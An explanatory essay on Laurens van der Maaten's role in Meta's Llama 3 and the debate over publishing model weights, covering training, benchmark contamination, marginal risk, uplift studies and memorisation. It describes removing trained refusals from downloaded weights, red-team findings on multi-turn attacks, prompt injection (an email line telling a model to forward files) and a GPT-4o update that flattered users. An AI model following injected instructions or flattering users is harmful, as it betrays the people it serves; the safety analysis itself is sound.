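# Laurens van der Maaten, Llama 3 and Meta's release of model weights

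## What van der Maaten did on Llama 3

Laurens van der Maaten is a machine-learning researcher who was technical co-lead for Llama 3, the family of language models that Meta released in 2024. Meta made the models available to download, citing its own safety tests as justification. They included the largest, which Meta considered roughly as good as its competitors' best closed models. Van der Maaten joined Meta in 2015, was still there in mid-2025, and has since moved to Anthropic, a rival developer. He has said little in public about Llama, and most of the evidence about his role comes from a few short biographies and a paper that lists several hundred names.

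### Weights and the two stages of training

A language model is a function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time to improve the predictions. The result is a file of weights, and anyone who has that file and enough hardware can run the model or train it further for their own purposes. At two bytes per number, the 405 billion weights of the largest Llama 3 model take up about 810 gigabytes.

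An open-weight release is the publication of the file containing a model's weights, with or without the training data and code behind it. Meta calls Llama "open source", a term that critics reserve for releases with freer licences and more disclosure. It released Llama 3 under a licence it wrote itself. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private. Its customers send text to the company's servers, and the company can change or withdraw the service at any time. Meta cannot change or withdraw copies of Llama 3's weights that other people have already made.

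*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) divides the making of such a model into two stages. In pre-training, engineers run an enormous amount of text through the model and adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The model learns the structure of language and a great deal about the world, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. If someone types in a question, it may carry on with more questions. Post-training covers all later training and teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and turn down some requests. Meta filtered some unsafe websites out of the pre-training text, but it trained refusals and other safety behaviour into the model during post-training. Meta published both versions of each model, so a person who downloads the pre-trained one gets weights that never went through the safety training.

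### From image recognition to running a research group

Van der Maaten had used the same two-stage recipe on pictures years earlier. In Super Data Science Podcast's *Big A.I. R&D Risks Reap Big Societal Rewards* (2023), he recalled that when he arrived at Meta, the usual way to build an image-recognition system was to have people label photographs by hand. He thought this was wasteful because so many pictures on the web already had some text attached. Hashtags were the most informative kind of text, though the most common ones, such as the tag for "throwback Thursday", give almost no information about a picture, and the training had to correct for them. By about 2018 his group had pre-trained models on some 3.5 billion tagged images and then fine-tuned them on smaller, carefully labelled sets, which greatly improved accuracy. He told the interviewer that large language models follow "basically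 that same approach", and that he had not expected this.

He came to Meta from academia. He received his doctorate from Tilburg University in 2009, and held a research post in San Diego and then a tenured assistant professorship at Delft. His best-known work is t-SNE, which he devised with Geoffrey Hinton to draw complicated data as a flat map on which similar items sit close together. He was also lead developer of CrypTen, software that lets two parties train a model on their combined data without revealing their data to each other. CrypTen splits each number into random-looking shares. For example, one party holds 7 and the other 5, which add up to 12. If each doubles its share, the shares add up to 24, and the party holding the 7 never learns the original number. He put the resulting slowdown at around a hundredfold, too much for training a model the size of Llama 2.

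By 2023 van der Maaten was a senior research director at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research division. On his website, he says his team there had more than 130 researchers and lists among its results Cicero (a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy), the protein models ESM-2 and ESMFold, and the first Llama. According to an undated OECD.AI biography, the first Llama, Cicero and ESMFold were "developed under his leadership".

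It is unclear how much that phrase implies. The OECD.AI biography uses it for both the first Llama and Cicero, but when asked in the 2023 interview how he kept up with so many projects, he gave Cicero as an example of one in which he had no very deep technical involvement. He said he created the conditions for such teams to succeed by finding them resources and sometimes pressing them to take bigger risks. On his website, he writes that he led the team "before working on Llama", and in the next sentence he counts Llama among that team's results. Together, these statements suggest that he managed the organisation that produced the first Llama and worked on the models himself only later.

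### Technical co-lead

Van der Maaten gives his last position at Meta as Distinguished Research Scientist and "technical co-lead for Llama 3". His speaker biography for CVPR 2025, a computer-vision conference where he gave a keynote on the Llama models, also says he co-led the development of Llama 3, and adds that he led the development of the "Llama 4 Reasoning model". That last credit is hard to match to a release. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of public material on Llama 4, covers two released models, Scout and Maverick, and a third, Behemoth, which Meta had only previewed.

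Conference biographies usually come from the speaker, so these two sources may well not be independent. The Llama 3 paper is separate evidence, though for a weaker claim. It lists van der Maaten among more than 200 "core contributors", who worked on Llama 3 for at least two thirds of the project's duration. A second list names "contributors", who worked on it for at least one fifth. Both lists are alphabetical by first name and don't show who was responsible for any section, experiment or decision, so the paper confirms that he spent a long time on the project but not what rank he held. In the summer of 2023 he still described his work as that of a director overseeing many projects, so his full-time work on Llama 3 probably began after that.

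Several other people led parts of the work. *Lessons from Pre-training Llama 3* (Lewis, 2024), a seminar at Georgia Tech, describes Lewis as the head of pre-training research for the Llama models. In July 2024, Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, introduced Thomas Scialom as the leader of post-training for Llama 2 and then Llama 3. In a recruitment article of 15 August, Meta (2024) describes a research manager, identified as Melanie K., as the leader of its text post-training research team. A technical co-lead presumably worked across these areas, but neither of van der Maaten's biographies specifies which decisions were his or names the person who shared the title.

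His place in Meta's organisation is uncertain too. The recruitment article describes a generative AI organisation (GenAI) in which exploratory researchers worked alongside product teams, and some of the staff Meta interviewed for the article had moved there from FAIR. None of van der Maaten's published biographies places him in GenAI. His Meta AI profile page still gives Facebook AI Research, FAIR's old name, even though it lists a publication from August 2024. The closest evidence of his position is in *Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models handle tasks that need two skills at once. The paper gives his affiliation as "Llama Team, AI @ Meta" and lists him as last author, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. His co-authors include Aston Zhang, Mike Lewis and Melanie Kambadur, who are very likely the Aston Z., Mike L.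 and Melanie K. in the recruitment article. He evidently worked with GenAI staff, whether or not he reported to a manager there.

### What the project built

Meta released Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in April 2024. In July, it updated both under the name Llama 3.1 and added the 405-billion-parameter model. The Llama Team calls the July versions "Llama 3".

The team pre-trained the largest model on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. These figures hang together by a common rule of thumb, under which training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

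6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Training the largest Llama 3 model took almost fifty times as much computation as training the largest Llama 2 model. It ran on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and hardware failures were routine. The team logged 148 interruptions caused by faulty chips and another 72 caused by the chips' memory.

With the computing budget fixed, the team had to decide how to divide it between a bigger model and more training text. In small trial runs at several budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations, it trained models of different sizes, plotted their prediction error and took the lowest point of each curve as the best size for that budget. The best number of training tokens grew with the budget C roughly as C^0.53, so a hundredfold increase in computation called for about eleven times as much text. Extending the trend to the full budget gave 402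 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The curves also became flatter as budgets rose, so a small departure from the ideal would make little difference to the error, and the team chose 405 billion parameters. It trained the two smaller models for much longer than was optimal by this method, which used training computation inefficiently but produced better models for the same running cost.

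About half of the training text was general knowledge. Mathematics and reasoning made up a quarter, code 17% and languages other than English 8%. The team attributed most of Llama 3's improvement to better, more varied data and greater scale, since the design had hardly changed from Llama 2.

The Llama Team deliberately kept the design simple. It lists "managing complexity" as one of three levers in building a good model, alongside data and scale, and gives two main examples. First, Llama 3 is a dense model, which uses all its parameters to process every token. The main alternative, a mixture of experts, sends each token through only some of its parameters. A mixture takes less computation to run for its size, but the team judged a dense model more stable to train. Second, post-training used fairly simple methods over several rounds. People wrote example answers for Llama to imitate. The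 team also had the model produce several answers to a prompt and kept the best, and it used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the weights so that an answer people preferred becomes more likely than one they rejected. It avoided more elaborate reinforcement-learning algorithms because it considered them less stable and harder to scale.

Lewis described the result to his Georgia Tech audience as a "surprisingly simple recipe". Meta chose a dense model for Llama 3 but built the next generation as mixtures of experts, as *The Llama 4 Herd* documents.

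Meta compared the finished model with its competitors on 16 standard tests. The 405-billion-parameter model scored higher than GPT-4 on 14 of them and higher than OpenAI's newer GPT-4o on nine. A selection, in percentages as of July 2024:

| Test | Llama 3 405B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
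| MATH (competition mathematics) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 88.6 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 88.0 |

The scores meant that people could download a model close to the best that any company was selling at the time. Developers have since released far stronger models.

### Two decisions about who did what

Scores like these are only meaningful if the model has not seen the test questions before. Benchmark questions circulate on the web, and a model trained on pages that contain them can score well from memory, a problem known as contamination. In an experiment near the end of pre-training, the Llama Team trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the practice problems that accompany two mathematics benchmarks. Its results on held-out questions rose by 24.0% on one and 6.4% on the other. The effect on the largest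 model was negligible. The team otherwise left such practice sets out of the data for that last phase of pre-training.

Meta also dealt with the problem through staffing. It had a separate team obtain and process the pre-training data, so that the people whose work would be judged by benchmark scores did not choose the text. Meta gave the data team strong incentives to keep benchmark material out. It also restricted access to human evaluations, in which people compare answers from different models. Only a small group of researchers who did not work on developing the model could run or see these evaluations, because developers who see the comparisons may tune a model to please a particular set of raters, even without meaning to.

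In the paper's conclusion, the Llama Team calls such organisational decisions "pivotal" to Llama 3 and says that technical papers rarely discuss them. The team does not measure the effect of either decision, which would be hard to do without building the model again under looser rules. These decisions resemble the work van der Maaten described in 2023, when he talked about creating the conditions in which a team can succeed. He may have had a part in them, but the team does not credit them to anyone by name.

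## The case for releasing the weights, and the objections

In August 2023, Jon Krohn, host of the Super Data Science Podcast, asked van der Maaten whether machine learning faced big ethical issues besides privacy and robustness. Van der Maaten said he was sure there were many, and that this was why Meta AI had always taken an open approach to research. Meta was open-sourcing models like Llama 2, he said, so that the community could "test those models, find the problems in them" and work with Meta on solving some of them.

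That is his clearest known public statement about releasing models. He made it eleven months before Meta published the largest Llama 3 model, and he was talking about a much weaker one. He was also explaining his employer's policy as a director there, so the answer doesn't show what he would have chosen himself.

He had just illustrated the kind of problem he had in mind with his own work on image recognition. He had once studied adversarial examples, pictures altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a recognition system gives the wrong answer. He lost interest when he noticed that the systems failed in more ordinary ways. In 2019 he and his colleagues compared the accuracy of image-recognition models around the world and found that it was typically higher in the United States and Europe than in Africa, Southeast Asia or Latin America. He said that to break the system he "just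 had to fly to another country", and gave the example of an Indian wedding, which is colourful and has no white dress.

The example is a good reason to have many kinds of people test a model, because developers are unlikely to notice what is missing from their own data. It is a weaker reason to publish weights, because Meta's own researchers found this fault, and anyone who can show a system pictures and read its answers could run the same kind of test.

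### His other public appearances

Krohn later asked what AI might achieve over the coming decades. Van der Maaten said he didn't think about it much, because progress that looks exponential may flatten into an S-shaped curve. He then talked about language models that assemble other software components from a description in plain English, and did not mention catastrophic risk.

Van der Maaten's keynote at the CVPR conference in June 2025, *The Llama Herd of Models*, was about where the technology was heading. In the abstract, he borrows the psychologists' distinction between fast, instinctive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). He writes that language models began as something like System 1 and are starting to acquire System 2 by reasoning through a problem before they answer. He proposes a "System 3" as the next frontier, in which models think together. Sahota, in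 *Van der Maaten's Three-System Roadmap to AGI Is Brilliantly Pragmatic*, an admiring post on a software company's blog, describes this as a network of specialised AI agents and people who find one another and collaborate. Sahota says such a network needs, among other things, to democratise the creation of agents, but a company could offer that through a closed service. Neither the abstract nor Sahota's post mentions publishing weights or catastrophic risk, though this is only weak evidence about what he said in the hour-long talk.

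He has also belonged to the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, though membership doesn't show what he thinks about the subject. His OECD.AI profile, *Laurens van der Maaten*, lists his jobs, projects and prizes but no opinions on openness or risk. He told Krohn that he used social media little and expected to be most active on Threads, Meta's short-message service, so any informal remarks would most likely be there.

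### The argument and how Meta extended it

His remark to Krohn is very short. As a full argument for publishing weights, it needs four premises:

1. People outside the company find faults that its own staff miss.
2. They need the weights to find them.
3. Someone then fixes the faults.
4. The gain in safety is larger than the harm from people who misuse the weights.

Van der Maaten spoke about finding and fixing faults. He didn't explain why testers need the weights themselves, and he didn't mention misuse.

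A year later, the Llama Team made much the same case as van der Maaten, though he may not have written the passage himself. In the conclusion of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the team writes that it is releasing the models so that researchers can scrutinise them and find ways to make them "better and safer". It also gives reasons that he had not. It expects the release to speed up useful applications and research, and it hopes to encourage other companies to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) in the open. It presents the release as following from "the positive outcomes" of its safety analyses.

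Relying on those analyses is in some tension with relying on outsiders. If outsiders regularly find serious faults that a company's tests miss, then passing the tests is poor evidence that a model is safe to publish. A company can consistently rely on both if it expects its own tests to rule out the severe dangers and outsiders to find milder problems, such as the trouble with weddings. The Llama Team may have meant something like this, but doesn't say so explicitly.

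Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the release more fully in a letter published with the models in July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. As TIME reported, he distinguished unintentional harm from deliberate misuse. He expected open models to cause less unintentional harm because more people can examine them, and said that open-source software had historically been more secure for this reason. He relied on a balance of power to counter misuse, with governments and large companies using their own AI and far greater computing power to hold off smaller bad actors.

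Zuckerberg also gave business reasons. Meta does not rely on selling access to models, so giving Llama away costs it little revenue. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform, as Meta's apps depend on Apple's. TIME noted his suggestion that companies with closed models warn about open ones partly because they sell access to their own. The same suspicion applies to Meta, which had commercial reasons to publish Llama even if the safety argument was weak. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, the blogger thezvi called Zuckerberg's letter a "standard issue open source manifesto" that lacked any sense of balance.

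### Finding faults, and the access it takes

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) accept much of the argument about outside scrutiny in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. They write that publishing weights lets more people study a model, which makes it more likely that someone will find harmful flaws, though this is "not guaranteed". Publishing weights has certainly led to research. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in 2025, independent researchers could do safety work on a system close to the best available.

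Fewer people can test the largest models than the word "public" suggests. Few university groups have the hardware to run the biggest Llama 3 model at full precision. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the computing power and expertise needed for the largest open models concentrate the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. The same requirements must also keep out many of the people who would test the models for free.

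Some research requires the weights. Interpretability researchers try to work out how the numbers inside a model produce its answers, and a service that returns only text doesn't give them those numbers. Tse and colleagues add that weights let outsiders check what a company says about its model and repeat one another's experiments, though nobody can reproduce the training without the data and code. Meta did not publish Llama 3's training data, so a researcher who found that the model did badly on some country's customs could measure the gap but not search the training text for its cause.

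Many other faults are visible to anyone who uses a model. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and outside evaluators without access to the weights found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues cite this case to show that a company can reverse a closed release, but it is also evidence that outsiders can find serious problems without the weights.

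Companies also have options between releasing the weights and withholding them, usually known as structured access. A company can give auditors full access before release, as Bengio and colleagues suggest, or open a model to progressively larger groups. It can also let customers train a model further on the company's own servers. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies that showed how further training weakens a model's safeguards used such services. Researchers have therefore been able to investigate even that danger without downloading the weights.

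Under structured access, the company decides who can use the model and on what terms, and it can change its mind. A researcher known for criticising the company, or a laboratory in a country it doesn't serve, might never get access. This is a serious objection to structured access as a permanent substitute for open weights, but a much weaker one to using it as a first stage. A company can publish weights later but can't take them back, so starting with limited access keeps both choices available when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. Casper and colleagues recommend more research on staged deployment because it lets developers watch for unexpected uses and revise their plans.

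### Fixing faults in copies that other people hold

Zuckerberg's comparison with open-source software is less convincing when it comes to fixing flaws. A programmer can usually find the faulty lines in a program, correct them and publish the change. A model's weights contain no such lines, so the usual remedy is more training, which produces a new set of weights. Everyone who holds the old set then has to decide whether to replace it.

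Bengio and colleagues point out that the publisher of an open model can't guarantee that anybody will adopt a correction. Tse and colleagues worry that when many applications rely on a few open models, an uncorrected bias or weakness will appear in all of them.

Websites that host weights can delete them, which deters many casual users, according to Bengio and colleagues, but anyone determined can keep a copy or post it elsewhere. Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 and which was being downloaded more than three million times a month. If evaluators had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI would have had no previous version to return everyone to.

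One argument for open weights is that users don't have to wait for the developer to act. A hospital can adapt a model that handles its medical notes badly, and speakers of a minority language can train one to serve them better. Faults that outsiders report can also improve the developer's next model, which seems to be what van der Maaten meant by working with Meta on solutions. Fixing the next model is probably good enough for a fault like the one with weddings, since the old model does limited harm while people switch. It is not good enough if the model helps people make weapons, because someone who wants that help will keep the old copy.

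### Misuse, and what to compare it with

Users can remove the refusals that a developer has trained into published weights, and thousands of modified text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation, according to Casper and colleagues. Whoever runs the model can also switch off any filters placed around it. The developer can no longer see how people use the model, whereas a company with a closed model can check who its customers are, look for signs of abuse and close accounts.

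People have already used open models to cause serious harm in one area. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Llama generates text, not images, but this misuse shows that some people will modify published weights to commit crimes and share the results.

The main reply is that only the added risk should count. Zuckerberg made this argument in his letter, where he wrote that the starting point should be whether a model can help someone do more harm than information they could quickly find with a search engine. Researchers call the difference marginal risk:

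marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes the model − risk if it does not

The second term includes whatever people can already do with search engines, textbooks and other models. If a model explains something dangerous that is already on the first page of search results, publishing the model adds very little risk, however alarming the answer looks. The principle seems right, because without it the argument against open weights would also apply to libraries.

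The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on 30 July 2024, a week after the largest Llama 3 model came out. NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It concluded that the government should not restrict open weights, and it recommended monitoring.

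NTIA had little evidence to work with. Its report excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which included many of the capable open models of the time, and the agency called it "extremely difficult" to quantify marginal risks and benefits. It suggested watching the best closed models for early warning, because open ones would probably match them within months or years. Organisations that commented estimated the delay at between six months and a year and a half, while Meta said no general estimate was possible.

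Marginal risk is hard to use in practice, partly because the baseline keeps changing. Each published model becomes one of the existing tools against which people judge the next one. Suppose that each of ten releases raises the risk of some kind of attack by 5%, which might look tolerable every time. Together they raise the risk to 1.05^10 ≈ 1.63 times its original level. Bengio and colleagues give the same warning, without the numbers. They add that the effects of a release depend so much on circumstances that they are hard to estimate at all, and with open weights the developer has to estimate them before a release that can't be reversed.

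The early-warning idea has since become more pressing. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. They also reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If that gap holds, open models will reach similar abilities within about a year, and their users will be able to remove any safeguards.

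Few people who study the problem conclude that developers should stop publishing weights. Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of publishing may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no substantial evidence that people are more likely to lose control of AI systems after open release than after closed release. They still want developers who publish weights to leave a wider safety margin and to become cautious at lower levels of dangerous capability, because those developers can't rely on monitoring or restricted access afterwards. Their advice has some credibility because one of the two organisations behind their framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes weights itself. Zuckerberg also became more cautious for a time, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose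 to open-source'*, but by August 2026 he was again arguing for open source, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

The case for publishing a strong model depends heavily on what its developer learned about it beforehand. Bengio and colleagues say developers should put open-weight models through the tests used for closed ones and then test further, because other people can retrain the model and remove its protections. If developers test only the version they release, they may be measuring refusals that someone who wants to misuse the model will have removed.

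## The safety tests behind the release

Meta's safety work on Llama 3 aimed to stop the model from giving harmful answers and to measure how much it could help someone hack a computer or plan an attack with a chemical or biological weapon. The measurements matter more to a decision about publishing weights, because people who download a model can remove its refusals.

### Safeguards trained into the weights

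The first safeguard was filtering the training text. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the Llama Team describes filters that removed websites likely to contain unsafe content or a lot of personal information, along with domains known for adult material. Filtering holds up better than Meta's other measures once someone has downloaded the model, because the model can't repeat pages it wasn't trained on. Someone could still train the model on the missing material, but they would have to find it first.

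The team doesn't mention removing scientific text about dangerous pathogens from the training data, which might have made the release safer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of the pre-training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to later training in that subject as models whose safeguards came from post-training. Meta could not have known this result when it released Llama 3.

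For safety post-training, the Llama Team collected two sorts of prompt. Adversarial prompts ask for something harmful, either directly or with a trick to get round a refusal. Borderline prompts sound similar but are harmless, such as a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. A model trained only on adversarial prompts might learn to refuse anything containing the word "steal". The team's annotators wrote careful answers to safety prompts for Llama to imitate. The team then used both sorts of prompt in direct preference optimisation, which worked particularly well when the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt had very different meanings.

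The team judged the results by two measures. The violation rate is the share of adversarial prompts that the model answers in a way that breaks Meta's safety policy. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that it declines to answer. Neither is much use alone, since a model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger proportion of safety examples than the 70-billion one to reach comparable safety. Safety training in English also carried over poorly to other languages, so the team had to collect examples for each language.

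The team tested the largest model with more than 4,000 prompts per language or capability and compared it with two commercial systems and a rival open model. With Meta's separate filter on, it was at least as safe as the commercial systems in every language Meta supported. Without the filter, it broke the policy much less often than the rival open model but refused more harmless prompts.

Outsiders can't check that comparison. Meta kept the test prompts internal, and it withheld the competitors' names because nobody else could reproduce the scores. This is an odd gap, since Meta defended the release partly by arguing that outsiders would examine the model.

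### The optional filter

Llama Guard 3 is a separate filter, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the team retrained to recognise unsafe text. It covers 13 categories of hazard, including hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons, plus the abuse of tools that run code. Developers can use it to check what people type, what Llama answers, or both.

In English, checking both cut violations by 86% and raised false refusals by 102%. These are changes relative to Llama 3 on its own, so their practical size depends on the starting rates. Suppose that Llama 3 alone gave 100 harmful answers to 1,000 adversarial prompts and wrongly refused 50 of 1,000 borderline ones. Those two starting figures are invented, and the other rows apply the team's percentages to them:

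| Setup | Harmful answers per 1,000 adversarial prompts | False refusals per 1,000 borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 alone (invented) | 100 | 50 |
| Filter on answers only | 25 | about 63 |
| Filter on prompts only | 24 | about 98 |
| Filter on both | 14 | 101 |

Checking only the answers removes 75 violations but adds about 13 false refusals. Checking the prompts as well removes another 11 violations and adds about 38 more false refusals. A company that runs a homework helper might accept those extra refusals, but one that runs a service for crime novelists probably wouldn't. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals than the table shows, because most of their requests are far from borderline. The filter was less effective in some other languages. Checking both prompts and answers cut violations by 59% in French and 51% in Thai.

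Llama Guard and the trained refusals are mainly for developers who want a well-behaved product, since anyone else with the weights can remove both. Tse and colleagues report that further training on common, harmless data can weaken the refusals, so even those developers can lose them by accident.

### The hacking study

Meta's best answer to the worry about misuse is therefore its two uplift studies, which compared people who had Llama 3 with people who had only the internet. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), Meta's companion paper on computer security, describes the hacking study in detail.

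Of the 141 Meta employees who volunteered, 62 completed the study. Half of those 62 had experience in offensive security, and half were technical staff without it. Each person spent an hour trying to break into a practice computer with the help of a search engine, then an hour on a different computer with both a search engine and Llama 3 405B. The researchers counted how many of four phases each person finished: finding the services that the target was running, spotting a weakness, getting in, and taking full control.

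The novices finished 32 of a possible 124 phases without Llama and 39 of 124 with it, an increase of 22%. The experts finished 6% fewer phases with Llama. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts). If Llama made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the novices' about a third of the time. No novice took full control of either computer.

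The result is hard to interpret because everyone used Llama in the second hour. People may have done better then because they had just practised, or worse because the session was running into their next meeting. If half the group had used Llama first, the researchers could have separated its effect from those of practice and time pressure. One participant was also reluctant to interrupt Llama's long answers while observers were watching. The researchers did assign the two computers in random order, so a difference in difficulty between them can't explain the outcome.

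Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was "smaller than preferred" and that the study could detect only large effects. The practice computers were also rated among the easiest on the website that supplied them. The study is decent evidence that Llama 3 did not turn novices into competent hackers in an hour, but weak evidence that it gave them no help, since the data are compatible with a real gain of 22%.

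It is also unclear which safeguards the researchers removed. Wan and colleagues call the participants' model "unmoderated", which might mean that it had no refusal training or only that it ran without a filter. The Llama Team doesn't specify this in its account of the study. Wan and colleagues are clearer about their test of phishing, in which a model tries to talk someone into opening a malicious file or giving away secrets. They used "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3 so that safety training would not hide what the model could do. Human graders gave the largest Llama 3 model 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness and GPT-4 Turbo 2.90. However, another language model simulated the victims, and only four people did the grading.

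In a further experiment, the researchers let Llama 3 attack a Windows computer on its own, typing commands and reading the results for 100 rounds. In 23 attempts, the largest model easily found open services but never ran a working exploit. The model had little extra tooling in this test. Wan and colleagues note that other researchers had improved results on the previous version of their benchmark by up to 20 times by giving models better tools and letting them work in several steps. People who download the weights can make such improvements for years, so the experiment gives a lower limit on what Llama 3 could do.

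### The chemical and biological study

For the second uplift study, Meta recruited teams of two and gave each team six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal scientific training and others had a moderate amount. The control teams had only the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3, which could search the web, run code and consult a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans for accuracy, detail, chance of avoiding detection and chance of success.

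*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports no significant uplift, either overall or in separate analyses of the two larger models and the two types of weapon. The Llama Team concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely. This test was more realistic than asking a model exam questions about biology, and giving the teams extra tools was a sensible way to avoid underestimating Llama.

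The published account leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the result. The team says a preliminary study showed that its sample was large enough, but doesn't give the number of participants, the scores, or the smallest effect the study could have detected. The team also doesn't report that anyone removed Llama's refusals. If the model still refused some requests, the study may understate what a copy without refusals could do.

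The study also covered only planning, and nobody in it did any laboratory work. But in its release-day statement, *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), Meta describes the testing as a check on whether Llama could help people "plan or carry out" attacks.

A later trial gives some idea of how large such a study has to be. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet. The others also had the best closed models of mid-2025, without the usual safety classifiers. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

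That result is too uncertain to be clearly negative. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data could not rule out that the models more than doubled a novice's chances. Hong and colleagues were unusually unlucky that hardly anyone finished, and Meta's graded scores should have needed fewer people to show a difference. Even so, "no significant uplift" from a study of unknown size is a weak basis for a decision that Meta could never reverse.

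### The less flattering results

Llama 3 405B did worse on some tests of whether other people could make it act against its own users. The Llama Team found that it complied with 10.4% of malicious prompts asking it to misuse a code interpreter, a tool that lets a model run the programs it writes. The 70-billion-parameter model complied with 3.8%. Wan and colleagues report a rate of 1% for the 405B model on what appears to be the same set of prompts, and neither paper explains the difference.

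Prompt injection succeeded against the 405-billion-parameter model 21.7% of the time. In a prompt injection, someone slips instructions into text a model is processing, such as a line in an email telling it to forward the recipient's files. Llama 3 was more vulnerable on average than GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, but less so than Mixtral, another open model. Meta released a small filter called Prompt Guard to detect these attacks. On a hard set of injections hidden in documents, it caught 71.4% and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text.

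These weaknesses are a problem for companies that build products on Llama, but they matter little for deliberate misuse by someone who has the weights, because that person doesn't need to trick the model.

Meta's red team, a group of specialists who attacked the model to find its faults, also worked mostly with prompts. It found that long conversations produced more harmful answers than single questions, and that several attacks kept working on successive versions of the model. The Llama Team used these findings to write new test prompts and training examples, but doesn't report how many of the attacks still worked on the released version. It acknowledges that skilled users may find new ways past the safeguards.

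### Memorised text

A developer who publishes weights also publishes any training text that the model has memorised. To measure memorisation, the Llama Team gave its models the beginnings of passages from the training data and counted how often they produced the exact continuation. The largest model did so an average of 1.13% of the time for 50-token passages in English and 3.91% for 1,000-token passages in all languages. The team called these rates low and roughly the same as Llama 2's. Meta says it had tried to reduce memorisation by deleting duplicate text and training on the same text fewer times.

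Van der Maaten had explained the general problem on the Super Data Science Podcast a year earlier, when asked about his privacy research. Encryption can protect data during training, he said, but people eventually have to decrypt the result, which can then leak information about the data. The standard protection is differential privacy, which limits how well anyone can tell whether a particular record was in the training data. He found this definition "a little bit weird", because an attacker who can ask that question must already have the record.

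He and his colleagues had proposed another measure, Fisher information loss, which limits how well someone with the trained weights or the model's outputs can reconstruct the training examples. Both protections add random noise, which makes the model less accurate. He declined to call his own measure better and said people should choose the one that fits what they are worried about.

Meta's test of Llama 3 gives neither kind of guarantee. It begins with text the tester already has, so it can't show how much someone could recover without knowing how a passage starts. Nothing links van der Maaten to designing or running the test.

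The averages also hide large differences between texts. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) examined 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that had circulated by file-sharing. They moved through each book in small steps, gave a model 50 tokens at a time, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. This probability is normally tiny. Even a model that assigns each correct token a 90% probability has only a 0.9^50 ≈ 0.5% chance of producing all 50.

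Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the sequences in Books3 on average, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Passages that it would reproduce at least half the time made up 43% of the Harry Potter book, and the researchers extracted a nearly perfect copy of the whole book by typing in its first few words. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta over its use of books, the figure was below 0.4%. As a check, the researchers ran the same procedure on books published after Llama's training and found only copyright notices and well-known quotations.

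The calculation uses the model's exact probabilities for each token, which anyone with the weights can compute. It is the kind of outside scrutiny van der Maaten had hoped for.

### What later tests have added

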